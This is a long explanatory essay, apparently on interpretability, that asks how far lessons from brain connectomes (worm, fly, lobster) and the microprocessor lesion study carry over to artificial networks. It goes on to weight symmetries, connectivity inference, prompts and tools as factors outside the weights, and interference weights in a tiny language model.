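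Part of the mismatch may have causes other than the wiring. The worms were held still, and the added proteins made them sluggish: they crawled at no more than 0.03 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms. The simulation's assumptions about timing may also be wrong. The responses varied from trial to trial in size, shape and sometimes even direction, and no fixed set of connection strengths would reproduce that without some account of the worm's changing state. But the strong responses to RID, and the pairs that had direct synapses but showed no response, don't depend on any simulation.

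The measured responses predicted the brain's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. Randi and colleagues recorded other worms without stimulating them and tried to predict which neurons would be active together. Raw synapse counts did badly and the simulation did somewhat better, but a model built from the measured responses did best, especially when they drove it with a well-chosen set of six neurons. The measured responses came from interventions, so they are closer to activation patching than to ordinary recording. Recording alone can reveal relationships only among neurons that happen to be active, which is the same problem as looking for h3 in recordings where x3 is always 0.

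### Predicting cells nobody had recorded

Wiring diagrams have predicted function much better in the fly's visual system. Its optic lobe has about 40,000 neurons on each side of the brain, which researchers have sorted into more than 200 types. They have recorded responses to images from fewer than 20% of the types confined to the lobe. Seung chose three types that nobody had recorded, together called Dm3, and tried to infer their function from their connections.

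Dm3's strongest input comes from neurons called Tm1. There is one Tm1 cell for each hexagonal pixel of the fly's eye, so Seung could map the pixels that feed each Dm3 cell. A typical Dm3 cell spreads across many pixels but receives strong input from only three, which lie in a straight line. Averaged over more than 1,200 cells, the maps for the three Dm3 types line up with the three axes of the hexagonal grid. Each cell's input region is about four times as long as it is wide. A cell that adds up the signals from a row of pixels should respond most strongly to a line or edge along that row, so Seung predicted that each Dm3 type detects edges at one of three orientations.

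The wiring around these cells supports that interpretation. Each Dm3 type connects mostly to the other two Dm3 types and seldom to its own. If Dm3 cells are inhibitory, as chemical and genetic evidence suggests, a cell that detects one orientation suppresses the cells that detect others, which would sharpen the response of each. Three other types, called TmY, appear to detect orientations roughly perpendicular to those Dm3 cells detect. They send signals to neurons that leave the optic lobe, and Seung proposed that the whole circuit helps the fly see shapes.

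Recordings have since backed up the central prediction. Currier and Clandinin (2025), in *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function*, measured the visual responses of 43 types of fly neuron and compared them with predictions from the connectome. The predictions were accurate for orientation, and Kyllmann and Keesey credit these recordings with verifying Seung's hypothesis about Dm3. An undergraduate thesis, *Connectomic Modeling of Orientation Selectivity in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* (2026), adds some support. Its simulation, with weights taken from the connectome, produced Dm3 responses that closely resembled recordings by Heng Wu at the Clark Lab. These results are good evidence that Dm3 cells detect orientation, but weaker evidence that flies use them to see shapes. Testing that would require an experiment on how flies behave without Dm3 cells.

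Seung relied on earlier recordings as well as wiring. Those recordings had shown that a Tm1 cell responds to a small round spot about one pixel wide. Without that fact, a map of Dm3's inputs would list connections to cells without showing what those cells respond to, much as the three-input network's weights don't show what x3 stands for.

Currier and Clandinin also found that the connectome was surprisingly poor at predicting the size of the area to which a neuron responds. This is odd, because the area seems like the easiest thing to read off a map of inputs. Currier (2025), in *Testing the power and limitations of predictive connectomics*, reports more of these comparisons, based on over 90 types of neuron:

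| Property or assumption | Did the connectome predict it? |
|---|---|
| Preferred orientation, direction and colour | Yes |
| Size of the area that a neuron responds to, from the spread of its branches | No |
| Strength of response, from the density of incoming synapses | Yes |
| Response as a sum of inputs weighted by synapse count | Poorly |
| Similar responses in neurons with similar wiring | No |

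The failure of the weighted sum matters most, because many simulations assume that neurons combine their inputs this way. Currier and Clandinin found that a neuron's strongest inputs tend to resemble one another and have more influence than their synapse counts suggest, so a model that gave those inputs extra weight might do better. The last row shows degeneracy in only one direction, since neurons with similar responses do tend to have similar wiring. The preprint of the same study concluded from this that physiology predicts wiring better than wiring predicts physiology, but the published abstract omits that claim.

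These results also cast doubt on another of Seung's predictions. He expected an edge just beyond the end of a TmY cell's area to boost the cell's response to an edge inside it, which might help a fly complete a broken outline. He warned that this prediction would fail if the area was longer than the wiring suggested, because the outer edge would then be inside the area too. The area may well be longer, since the connectome predicts size so badly.

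Another of Seung's ideas depends on a fact missing from the wiring diagram, the threshold at which a neuron responds. A neuron type he named LC10e receives signals from two TmY types that detect edges at different orientations. If LC10e needs both signals to respond, it may detect corners. If either signal is enough, it responds to an edge at either orientation. A unit that receives 1 from each of two inputs computes "and" with a threshold of 1.5 and "or" with a threshold of 0.5, although its connections are the same in both cases.

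Experiments have confirmed other predictions from fly connectomes too. Kyllmann and Keesey describe eight neurons that connect to the giant fibre neurons, which trigger the fly's escape. The connectome suggested that these eight should influence the escape circuit, and activating them did make the giant fibres more excitable. In another study, a model built from the wiring predicted that feedback connections are critical for neurons that respond to particular colours, and disrupting the feedback in living flies confirmed this prediction. But a review of successful predictions can't show how often such predictions fail, and in each case researchers needed an experiment to find out whether the prediction was right.

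### Wiring plus a task

Seung reasoned about a few connections at a time. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues built a working model of 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections in the parts of the fly's brain that detect motion (*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, 2024). The model's neurons belong to 64 types, and two neurons connect only if the connectome shows synapses between them.

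The connectome doesn't show how quickly a neuron reacts, what its voltage is at rest, or how strong a single synapse is. Lappalainen and colleagues treated these as unknowns but assumed that all neurons of a type share the same speed and resting voltage, and that all synapses from one type to another are equally strong. The strength of a connection is then its number of synapses times the unknown strength of one synapse. This left 734 free parameters, compared with more than a million without the connectome.

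They set these parameters by training the model to estimate how each part of the image was moving in short film clips shown to its simulated eye. A small extra network, the decoder, turned the simulated neurons' activity into that estimate. The decoder received activity from only one instant at a time, and motion can't be detected from a single instant, so the simulated neurons had to detect it. The training used no recordings from any fly.

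They trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies of real flies. Many neurons in the visual system respond more strongly either when the light gets brighter or when it gets darker. Experiments had established this preference for 32 types of neuron, and the median prediction of the ten versions was right for all 32. The single best version was right for 30, and random guessing would give about 16. The versions also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 neurons are sensitive to the direction of motion and that the neurons that feed them are not.

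Lappalainen and colleagues ran a control experiment that changes how to interpret this apparent success of training on a task. They built models with the full wiring and random values for the unknown parameters. The table compares the trained and random models with a third kind, which had to learn the synapse counts during training.

| Model | Brighter or darker | Direction of motion |
|---|---|---|
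| Full wiring, trained on motion | Accurate | Accurate |
| Full wiring, random parameters | Accurate | Poor |
| Connections and signs known, synapse counts learned | Accurate | Finds the sensitive cells but not their preferred directions |

So the most striking result, 32 out of 32, owes little to the training. It depends on the wiring and on the sign of each connection (excitatory or inhibitory), and the signs came from gene expression data. The sequence of signs along a pathway probably explains most of the result. For example, if brighter light excites one neuron and that neuron inhibits a second, the second will respond to darkness, almost regardless of how strong the connections are.

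Direction is different because it depends on timing. Suppose a neuron receives excitation from a point A in the image and inhibition from a neighbouring point B. A spot of light takes one step of time to move between the points. Excitation arrives at once, but inhibition arrives one step late:

| Movement | Excitation arrives | Inhibition arrives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A to B | Step 0 | Step 2 | The neuron responds |
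| From B to A | Step 1 | Step 1 | The two cancel |

If the excitation is delayed instead of the inhibition, the preferred direction reverses and the neuron responds only to movement from B to A, even though the connections and their signs are the same. The trained model detects motion in a similar way, with fast excitation and delayed inhibition reaching T4 from different places. Nobody can read these delays from a connectome, but training the model on the right task often recovered them.

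Training wasn't enough without detailed wiring either. Models built only from data on which types of neuron connect, not which individual neurons, predicted activity poorly. Although Lappalainen and colleagues trained their model without recordings, they used knowledge that came partly from recordings. They knew that this circuit detects motion and which published results to check the model against. For a circuit with an unknown purpose, researchers would first have to guess what task to train the model on.

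### Same wiring, different activity

Even with the right wiring and the right task, the 50 versions differed in how the neuron subtype T4c responded to motion. Real T4c neurons respond to upward motion. In the model, T4c responded to upward motion in some versions, to downward motion in others, and to neither in a third group. The three groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the correct group did best, but only slightly. Someone who trained a single version could easily have ended up with a T4c that responded to downward motion.

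The upward and downward groups also differed in two of the neurons that inhibit T4c, called Mi4 and Mi9. In the upward group, Mi4 responds to brightening and Mi9 to darkening, as in real flies, while in the downward group these responses are reversed. If a researcher records T4c in a living fly, finds that it responds to upward motion, and discards every version in which it doesn't, the remaining versions are also right about Mi4 and Mi9.

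The exclusive-or part of the three-input network shows how this can happen. Suppose someone has mapped every connection and its strength but can't see the constants that the units add to their sums. If the task is exclusive-or, any value of t from 0 upwards will do:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + t)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1)
y  = h1 - 2·h2 - t
```

With t = 0, this is the original network, and h1 takes the values 0, 1 and 2. With t = 3, h1 takes the values 3, 4 and 5, and the output is the same. No one can distinguish the two networks from the wiring and the task, however many tests they run. But h1 equals t when both inputs are off, so a single recording of h1 then is enough to tell them apart. That recording also determines the constant in the output unit, which nobody recorded.

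Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, turned this idea into a theory for networks whose neurons feed back on one another. They gave a "student" network the same wiring as a simulated "teacher" network, but not the properties of its individual neurons. A student can learn the teacher's task and still have quite different internal activity. So they trained the student to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons and checked whether the rest of its activity also matched.

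With the teacher's wiring and recordings from a few neurons, the student predicted the unrecorded neurons well above chance. The number of recordings needed depends on how many independent patterns the network's activity contains, not on how many neurons it has. A large network whose neurons mostly rise and fall together might need very few. Without the teacher's wiring, matching the recorded neurons didn't help the student predict the others. This is the strongest argument for needing both kinds of evidence, because each failed alone at something they could do together.

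Researchers can also use the theory to estimate which neurons to record first. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar applied it to two networks based on real connectomes, the circuit that controls movement in fly larvae and the one that tracks which way an adult fly is facing. But the teachers were simulations, so the student's wiring diagram was correct and complete. In the worm, some signals travel outside the wiring, so a student built from the connectome would lack some of its teacher's signaling paths.

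Lappalainen and colleagues also tested when wiring and a task are enough to predict neural activity without any recordings. They trained networks to read handwritten digits, then trained a second set with the same connections but unknown strengths, and compared the activity of matching neurons. The median correlation was 0.85 when only 10% of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80% did. A sparse network has more absent connections, and knowing which ones are absent rules out many ways of doing the task. When the second set also had noisy estimates of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. Rough knowledge of the weights therefore improved the match more than sparse wiring did, which may be why synapse counts helped so much in the fly.

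### A worm's brain in a fly's body

The fly model is convincing because Lappalainen and colleagues checked its neurons against real ones. Some projects instead attach a simulated brain to a simulated body and judge the result by how the animal moves. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) aims to show why this test isn't enough. One of the paper's reviewers describes it as a reply to Eon Systems, a company that claimed to have "uploaded" a fly's brain.

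Brunton and colleagues connected a simulated worm brain to a detailed physical model of a fly's body. They built the brain from the *C. elegans* connectome, using synapse counts to set the strengths of connections and each neuron's chemical type to set their signs. The body had 148 sensors for the positions and movements of its body and legs, and 42 actuators to drive the legs. They connected the fly's sensors to the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random. They then trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs, rewarding it for matching the movements of real walking flies.

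The combined model walked like a fly, with realistic joint angles and leg coordination, even though worms have no legs and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons. Only the network connecting the worm's brain to the fly's legs was trained. It learned to pick out what it needed from the rich mixture of changing signals that the worm's neurons supplied. Brunton and colleagues conclude that a model can behave realistically without being biologically realistic inside, and that we can learn nothing about either animal from theirs.

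The first part of that conclusion is secure because one example is enough to prove it, but the second part is less certain. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain, but they didn't test this, and a reviewer asked them to do so or to shuffle the worm's connections. Two reviewers also pointed out that worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so the connectome may have contributed a real rhythm, which walking also needs. One of them suspected that a task such as navigating by sight would have been much harder for the worm's brain. If so, the match in behaviour would carry a little information about the wiring, but nobody could tell how much from watching the fly walk.

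A reviewer also asked how anyone could have discovered that the model was meaningless without knowing it from the start. If the brain had come from a fly and the sensors had been connected correctly, the walking would have looked just as good, and the trained network might still have produced it alone. The fly vision model has some protection against this mistake. Its decoder can't detect motion on its own, models with random parameters did worse at the task and failed to predict direction, and dozens of neuron types have published recordings to compare with the simulation. Researchers could have checked the sphinx's worm neurons the same way, because Randi and colleagues had already measured how most pairs of neurons in the worm's head respond to each other. The sphinx's brain would probably have matched those measurements poorly even before anyone attached it to the fly, because it was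 built in much the same way as the simulation that did worse than guessing the average.

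## How far does the lesson from brains apply to artificial networks?

The simulated worm brain failed partly because nobody knew which parameter values to use. An artificial network's weight file contains those values, so a connectome and a set of weights are less alike than they first seem. The table lists what a connectome leaves out.

| Missing from a connectome | Does a weight file supply it? |
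|---|---|
| Whether a connection excites or inhibits | Yes, because each weight is positive or negative |
| How strong a connection is | Yes, as an exact number |
| How a cell responds to its inputs, and how fast | Partly. The biases are in the file, but the nonlinear function and the order of the layers are in the code |
| Chemical signals that bypass the wiring | Nothing to supply, because no such signals exist within a forward pass |
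| Chemicals that change what a circuit does | No. The nearest equivalent is the prompt, which isn't in the file |
| Changes since researchers made the map | Nothing to supply until someone retrains the network, though the system around it may change |

The entry about cells matters because weights alone don't determine a network's output. Running the three-input network's weights with plain sums instead of ReLU would give −113 on (0,0,0) instead of 0. But anyone who has both the weights and the code can run the network and get every activation right, apart from rounding errors, so the worm simulation's failure is no reason to expect weights to fail in the same way.

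Reproducing a network's activity isn't the same as explaining it, though, and neuroscientists have tested that difference on a machine they already understood.

### A chip with nothing left out

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's game console. Another team had already photographed the silicon and traced the connections of its 3,510 transistors. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to start old video games. It had no randomness and only one type of transistor, and Jonas and Kording could record or change anything in it.

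Engineers explain this chip in terms of a few parts. A decoder turns each instruction from memory into control signals, registers hold numbers, and an arithmetic unit adds and compares them. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether neuroscience's standard analyses would recover that organisation.

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* describes an experiment modeled on lesion studies, in which researchers damage part of a brain and see what the animal can no longer do. The experimenters forced each of a chip's transistors permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

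| Effect of forcing one transistor on | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| No game fails | 1,565 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly off.) The transistors make up simple circuits such as adders, and a fault in one of them stops a game only if the game needs that circuit before its first frame. None of the 186 is therefore a *Donkey Kong* transistor, though that would be a natural conclusion to draw. Testing three different games would probably have produced a different list of seemingly specialized transistors.

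The other analyses also produced results that looked like discoveries. The activity of some transistors rose and fell with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although Jonas and Kording knew that the five they displayed had no direct role in setting it. Grouping transistors by their wiring produced several "types", although the chip physically has only one. When they compressed the activity of all 3,510 transistors into six signals, two followed the chip's clock and another followed its switching between reading and writing memory. The clock and the read-write switching are real features of the chip, but identifying them falls far short of explaining how it adds two numbers.

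Jonas and Kording needed a wiring diagram to build their simulation, so they don't conclude that such diagrams are useless. They think they would have done better if they had controlled which instructions the chip ran, or if they had known that chips contain adders and looked for them. Their experiments covered only the start-up of three games, with nobody playing, which is a narrow sample of what a processor does.

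Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, called the comparison between brains and chips "provocative, but misleading" in Science News's *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016). A brain has spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, its connections change as it learns, and its software and hardware are the same thing, whereas a chip keeps them separate. Michael Lewicki of Case Western Reserve University objected in Communications of the ACM that one group's failure doesn't show that a whole field would fail after decades of developing specialised tools. He agreed, though, that it is very hard to work out what a circuit does by inspecting its components, and that more data won't solve this.

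Sejnowski's point about software applies only partly to language models. Training stores information in a model's weights, much as learning stores it in a brain. But a prompt also works a little like a program, because a model with the same weights can translate a letter or write a poem depending on the prompt.

*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, by a neuroscientist who blogs as vigji, raises a more useful objection for artificial networks. Engineers design computers in separate layers so that someone writing a game needn't think about transistors. We therefore shouldn't expect a single transistor to have much to do with the barrels and gorillas in a game. Training a network creates no such separation, because it adjusts every weight according to the final output. We should therefore expect individual parts of a trained network to be more closely related to what the network does than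 transistors are to a game.

The evidence mostly supports this. When Elhelo and Geva switched off the attention heads whose weights scored highest for capital cities, the model lost the ability to name capitals and very little else. Removing a transistor that was really specific to *Donkey Kong* would have a similarly narrow effect. Elhelo and Geva could tell that the effect was narrow only because they had also tested other tasks. The chip example is a good warning against relying on lesion results from a few tasks, and against labelling a unit by whatever its activity happens to follow.

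Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, draw a broader lesson from the chip. They call inferring a function directly from a wiring diagram "at best, aspirational", because researchers who seem to work upwards from the hardware nearly always know beforehand what it does. Barn owls, for example, have a group of neurons whose incoming fibres vary systematically in length. Someone who knows that owls find prey by sound can see that the fibres might measure the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other, but without that knowledge they probably wouldn't have measured the fibres at all. Elhelo and Geva similarly had to write down "country to capital" before they could search the weights for it.

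### Different weights, same function

Even a complete set of exact weights can be misleading, because many different sets do the same thing. Take the unit h3 from the three-input network, double its incoming weights and bias, and halve its outgoing weight:

```
before:  h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 10·x3 - 11.5)      outgoing weight 10
after:   h3 = ReLU(2·x1 + 2·x2 + 20·x3 - 23)    outgoing weight 5
```

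On (1,1,1), h3 is now 1 instead of 0.5, but it still adds 5 to the output. On the other seven inputs it is still 0. Any positive number α works in place of 2, because ReLU(α·z) = α·ReLU(z). *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) explains that each hidden unit in a ReLU network can have its own α without changing the network's function.

So the weight of 10 on x3 could just as well be 20 or 0.01. A method that ranks weights by raw size, or deletes the small ones, can give different answers for two networks that behave identically. Rescaling the weights this way doesn't change the ratios between a unit's incoming weights and its bias, and those ratios determine which inputs turn it on. It also doesn't change the product of the weight into h3 and the weight out of it (10 × 10 = 20 × 5 = 100).

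*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that rescaling fails for two other common nonlinear functions, sigmoid and tanh, although reordering the units of a layer works with any function. With tanh, you can still flip the sign of all the weights into and out of a unit, according to Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. Attention weights can be changed in more ways without affecting the output. For example, you can double a head's query weights and halve its key weights, because only their product determines where the head attends. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by analyzing the products instead of the separate matrices.

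Recording activations doesn't solve the problem, since h3 itself changed from 0.5 to 1. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to read handwritten digits, then changed its weights until its hidden activations on 1,024 images looked like a picture of two elephants. The network still put every training image in the same class as before. They could also add units with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of 0. A recording would show these units responding to the images, but only the outgoing weights would show that the network's output doesn't depend on them.

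Braun, Grant and Saxe give a reason why elephants are unlikely to appear in ordinary training. They proved that, in networks without nonlinear functions, resistance to noise in the weights forces the hidden activations to reflect the task, while accuracy on new data and resistance to noise in the inputs do not. Suppose one unit has an incoming weight of 10 and an outgoing weight of 10, and another has weights of 1 and 100. Both multiply their input by 100. Adding 0.1 to every weight raises the balanced unit's total to 102.01 and the other's to 110.11. Training that favours small weights also tends to favour the balanced version, so real networks probably have much less arbitrary activity than the theory allows.

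Biologists know of a messier kind of degeneracy, in which circuits with different parameters behave similarly. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, modeled the circuit that produces a rhythm in a lobster's stomach, using three neurons and seven synapses. They simulated every combination of five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, for a total of 20,250,000 circuits.

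About 20% of the circuits fired in the right order. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, the rhythm also matched recordings from 99 lobsters on all 15 measurements. Two circuits could have very similar rhythms even when every conductance that Prinz and colleagues compared differed by at least a factor of three. These conductances set the strength of synapses and of currents within cells. Among the matching circuits, six of the seven synapses took every strength tested, from zero to the maximum. The seventh was almost always weak, so its strength did help predict whether a circuit would match. Other circuits had identical synapses but very different rhythms, because their neurons had different properties.

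The lobster circuits pose a harder problem than rescaled ReLU units. Researchers can undo the rescaling with a convention, such as scaling every unit's incoming weights to length 1. No formula turns one lobster circuit into another, and the circuits' rhythms are only similar. They may be different mechanisms, in which case an explanation of one wouldn't apply to another.

It's less clear that real lobsters vary this much. Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues question the conclusion in *Models wagging the dog*, based on their own experiments and models. Prinz and colleagues also note that a real circuit has to keep working when chemicals alter its cells and synapses, which might rule out many of their successful models. Artificial networks could also be tested under more conditions. Two networks that agree on ordinary text may differ on strange text, and the more conditions they agree under, the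 less their mechanisms can differ.

### Working back from activity to wiring

Neuroscientists who have recordings but no wiring diagram often try to infer the connections from the activity. An artificial network's weights are already known, but interpretability researchers still infer connections between features from recorded activations, and they can make the same mistakes.

Das and Fiete (2020) tested several inference methods on simulated neurons arranged in a ring, as Medical Xpress reports in *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits…* (2020). Each neuron had the same pattern of connections to its neighbours, and Das and Fiete varied only the overall strength of those connections. When the connections were strong, the methods tended to infer connections between neurons that were highly correlated but not connected. Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased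 in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020) adds that the error persists with any amount of data, even when researchers record every neuron.

It may seem odd that unlimited data can't fix this. The cause is a mismatch between how the network works and how the inference method assumes it works, which a very small example can show. Suppose unit A is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, and units B and C each compute the size of A without its sign:

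| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose A drives both B and C, which aren't connected to each other, and a method assumes that C is a weighted sum of A and B. The best fit, C = 0·A + 1·B, is perfect. The method would infer a connection from B to C that doesn't exist and miss the real one from A to C, and more data wouldn't change the result. Setting B to 0 would reveal the error, because C wouldn't change.

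Connections can be inferred from activity when the assumptions are right. *Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons from simulated spiking activity* reports a method that misclassified fewer than 1% of the connections among 1,000 simulated neurons under ideal conditions. Inference may be harder in real brains. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity across brain areas* could match brain recordings only with a strongly connected model, and Das and Fiete found the errors when connections were strong. In a model of the motor cortex, *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* found that networks with no connections among their neurons fitted the recorded activity about as well as networks with strong ones.

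Transcoders can also fit a network's activity well but get its connections wrong, as happened with transcoders that spanned several layers of a small logical network. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) suggests addressing this problem in brains by briefly suppressing activity and recording what happens before it settles. Researchers can do better in an artificial network because they can change any activation and also check the weights.

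### The system around the weights

A language model's weights and code exactly determine how likely each next token is after a given text. A deployed assistant runs that calculation thousands of times inside a larger program, which supplies most of what corresponds to a brain's missing factors.

The prompt is the closest thing a language model has to a chemical that changes what a brain circuit does. For example, a company's hidden instructions can make its assistant refuse a request it would otherwise answer. In the three-input network, switching on x3 similarly changes what the same weights compute from x1 and x2.

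Stored memory can change a system's behavior while its weights stay fixed. If an assistant saves a note on Monday and the program running it adds the note to Friday's prompt, the assistant may act differently on Friday, but comparing the weight files from the two days would show no difference.

Tools let one of a model's outputs affect another through routes outside the network's wiring. For example, a model can write a file, run a program on it and read the result an hour later. This is a bit like the worm's neuropeptides, which travel from one neuron to another without a synapse. Because of these outside routes, a correct account of the model can still give a wrong prediction of how the model and its tools behave together. For example, if someone has rigged a calculator, a model that correctly copies its answer will still give a wrong answer.

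Sampling adds the randomness. The model gives each possible token a score z, and the program turns the scores into probabilities with a setting called the temperature, T:

```
probability of a token = exp(z/T) / (sum of exp(z/T) over all tokens)
```

Suppose only two tokens are possible. "Stop" has a score of 2, and "delete" has a score of 0.

| Temperature | Probability of "delete" |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8% |
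| 1 | 11.9% |
| 2 | 26.9% |

The temperature isn't part of the weights, but here it makes an unwanted deletion 15 times as likely. A single choice like this can also change the rest of a long task.

One big difference from the worm is that the factors missing from an artificial network's weight file can be recorded. Nobody can yet keep a full record of the neuropeptides in a living brain, but a company can log every prompt, saved note, tool result and sampled token, then rerun the model on the same text. These logs help explain what a system has already done, but they are less useful for judging a model before release. If anyone can download the weights, the developer won't know what most prompts and tools will be.

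### What to borrow from network neuroscience

*A Path Already Walked*, an anonymous workshop draft from 2026, argues that interpretability should adopt the methods of network neuroscience, which describes a brain as a graph of nodes and connections. That field distinguishes three kinds of connection. In a language model, structural connections would be the weights, functional connections would be correlations between activations, and effective connections would be the effects that researchers measure by intervening.

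The draft's most useful suggestion is to compare a network's connections with what chance would produce. Neuroscientists say that a network has a "rich club" if its best-connected nodes tend to connect to one another. But well-connected nodes will often connect by chance. In a network with 200 connections, two nodes with 20 connections each would share 20 × 20 / 400 = 1 connection on average if the links were random, while two nodes with two connections each would share 0.01. To show that a network has a rich club, researchers therefore need to compare it with random networks in which each node has as many connections as it does in the original. Interpretability papers that present a graph of features would benefit from the same comparison.

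*A Path Already Walked* also asks researchers to state what counts as a node, how they measure a connection, which prompts they use and what behaviour the graph should predict. The draft lists eight claims to test, each with a result that would count against it, but reports no experiments. For example, groups of closely connected heads might correspond to functions such as copying or refusing requests. This claim fails if the match is no better than random.

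One of the draft's proposed measurements estimates the effect of one part on another from the gradient, meaning how much the second part changes when the first changes very slightly. This estimate can miss a large effect. On the input (1,1,0), the sum inside h3 is −9.5, so a slight change in x3 has no effect and the gradient is 0, but changing x3 all the way to 1 raises the output from 0 to 5. If x3 is 0 in every prompt, the graph will have no connection from x3 to h3. The draft does warn that the gradient is only a local estimate and not an intervention.

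It also describes how easily such graphs can mislead. Researchers have to choose a threshold for which connections to keep, whether to ignore their direction and sign, and which random networks to use for comparison. Each choice can change the answer. Some statistics may mean little in a language model. For example, measures of how quickly a signal can cross a brain become trivial when attention connects nearly everything to everything else.

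Neuroscience hasn't been successful enough to justify adopting its methods without testing them. Grace Lindsay, who works on psychology and data science at New York University, has proposed merging the two fields, but The Transmitter quotes her as saying that neuroscience would benefit the most. The comparisons with chance are worth adopting now, since they take little effort and can only make claims more careful. Researchers should first check that the graph statistics can recover the organisation of a network whose mechanism is already known, as Jonas and Kording recommended for the tools that failed on their chip.

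## Can large weights be trusted without data?

The obvious way to choose which connections to include in a graph of a network is to keep the largest weights. In a language model, the weights in the file mostly connect units that mix several features, so researchers instead calculate "virtual weights" between features. A virtual weight is the direct effect of one feature or token on another, found by multiplying the weight matrices between them. The "what to copy" tables that Elhage and colleagues computed for attention heads consist of virtual weights. Virtual weights can be computed without running the network and are the same for every input.

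Some large weights are side effects of superposition. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that when two layers hold their features in superposition, the weights between those features overlap too. This creates interference weights, which are irrelevant or harmful to the network's behaviour.

### Three features in two dimensions

Take the earlier case of three features that share a layer of only two numbers, in directions 120 degrees apart, and suppose the network has to recover all three on the other side:

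```
feature 1:  ( 1.00,  0.00)
feature 2:  (-0.50,  0.87)
feature 3:  (-0.50, -0.87)
```

Each output measures how far the two numbers point in its feature's direction, then applies ReLU. Multiplying the directions together gives nine virtual weights:

| | From feature 1 | From feature 2 | From feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To output 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| To output 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| To output 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

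With three dimensions to work in, the network could have had 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else. The six weights of −0.5 are interference, and how much harm they do depends on the input:

| Features present | Sums before ReLU | Outputs | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |

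If the features only occur one at a time, ReLU removes all the interference. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gives the same reason why negative interference does limited damage. But if the features often occur together, the same weights ruin the output, and the nine numbers don't show which is the case.

We can recognise the interference weights in this example because they are smaller, but interference weights can also be the largest. Suppose output 1 needs feature 1 at only 0.3 of its full strength, so the network shortens the direction that output 1 reads. The weights from feature 1 are then 0.3, −0.5 and −0.5, and the two largest in magnitude are both interference.

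### From 2.9 million weights to 331 million

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) examines whether this happens in a trained language model small enough to check weight by weight. The model, built at Anthropic, has about 2.9 million parameters and a single layer with four attention heads and an MLP. Turner, Wu and Batson trained it on English text and computer code. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, then calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and next-token scores.

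The number of weights grows because everything in the model passes through a shared vector of 256 numbers. The model needs only 256 numbers for each token it reads and 256 for each token it can predict, but each pair of input and output tokens has its own virtual weight. The vocabulary has 4,096 tokens and a text can have 1,024 positions, so there are 5,120 possible inputs.

| Virtual weights | Calculation | Number |
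|---|---|---|
| Input to next-token score, directly | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Input to feature, directly | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Feature to next-token score | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Where each head attends | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |
| Input to next-token score, through a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Input to feature, through a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |

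The total is 331,350,016, more than 100 times the original number. The expanded model makes exactly the same predictions as the original, as long as the transcoder's errors are added back.

### Does a weight do anything, and does it help?

Turner, Wu and Batson score each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. Let a be the list of changes that the weight makes to the next-token scores, and p the model's probabilities for those tokens:

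```
effectiveness = ½ · average over text of Var_p(a)
```

Var_p(a) is the variance of those changes when each token counts in proportion to its probability. The formula uses Fisher information, a standard measure of how sensitive probabilities are to small changes, to estimate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. For a weight w that affects the score of a single token j, it simplifies to

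```
effectiveness = ½ · w² · average over text of s² · p_j · (1 − p_j)
```

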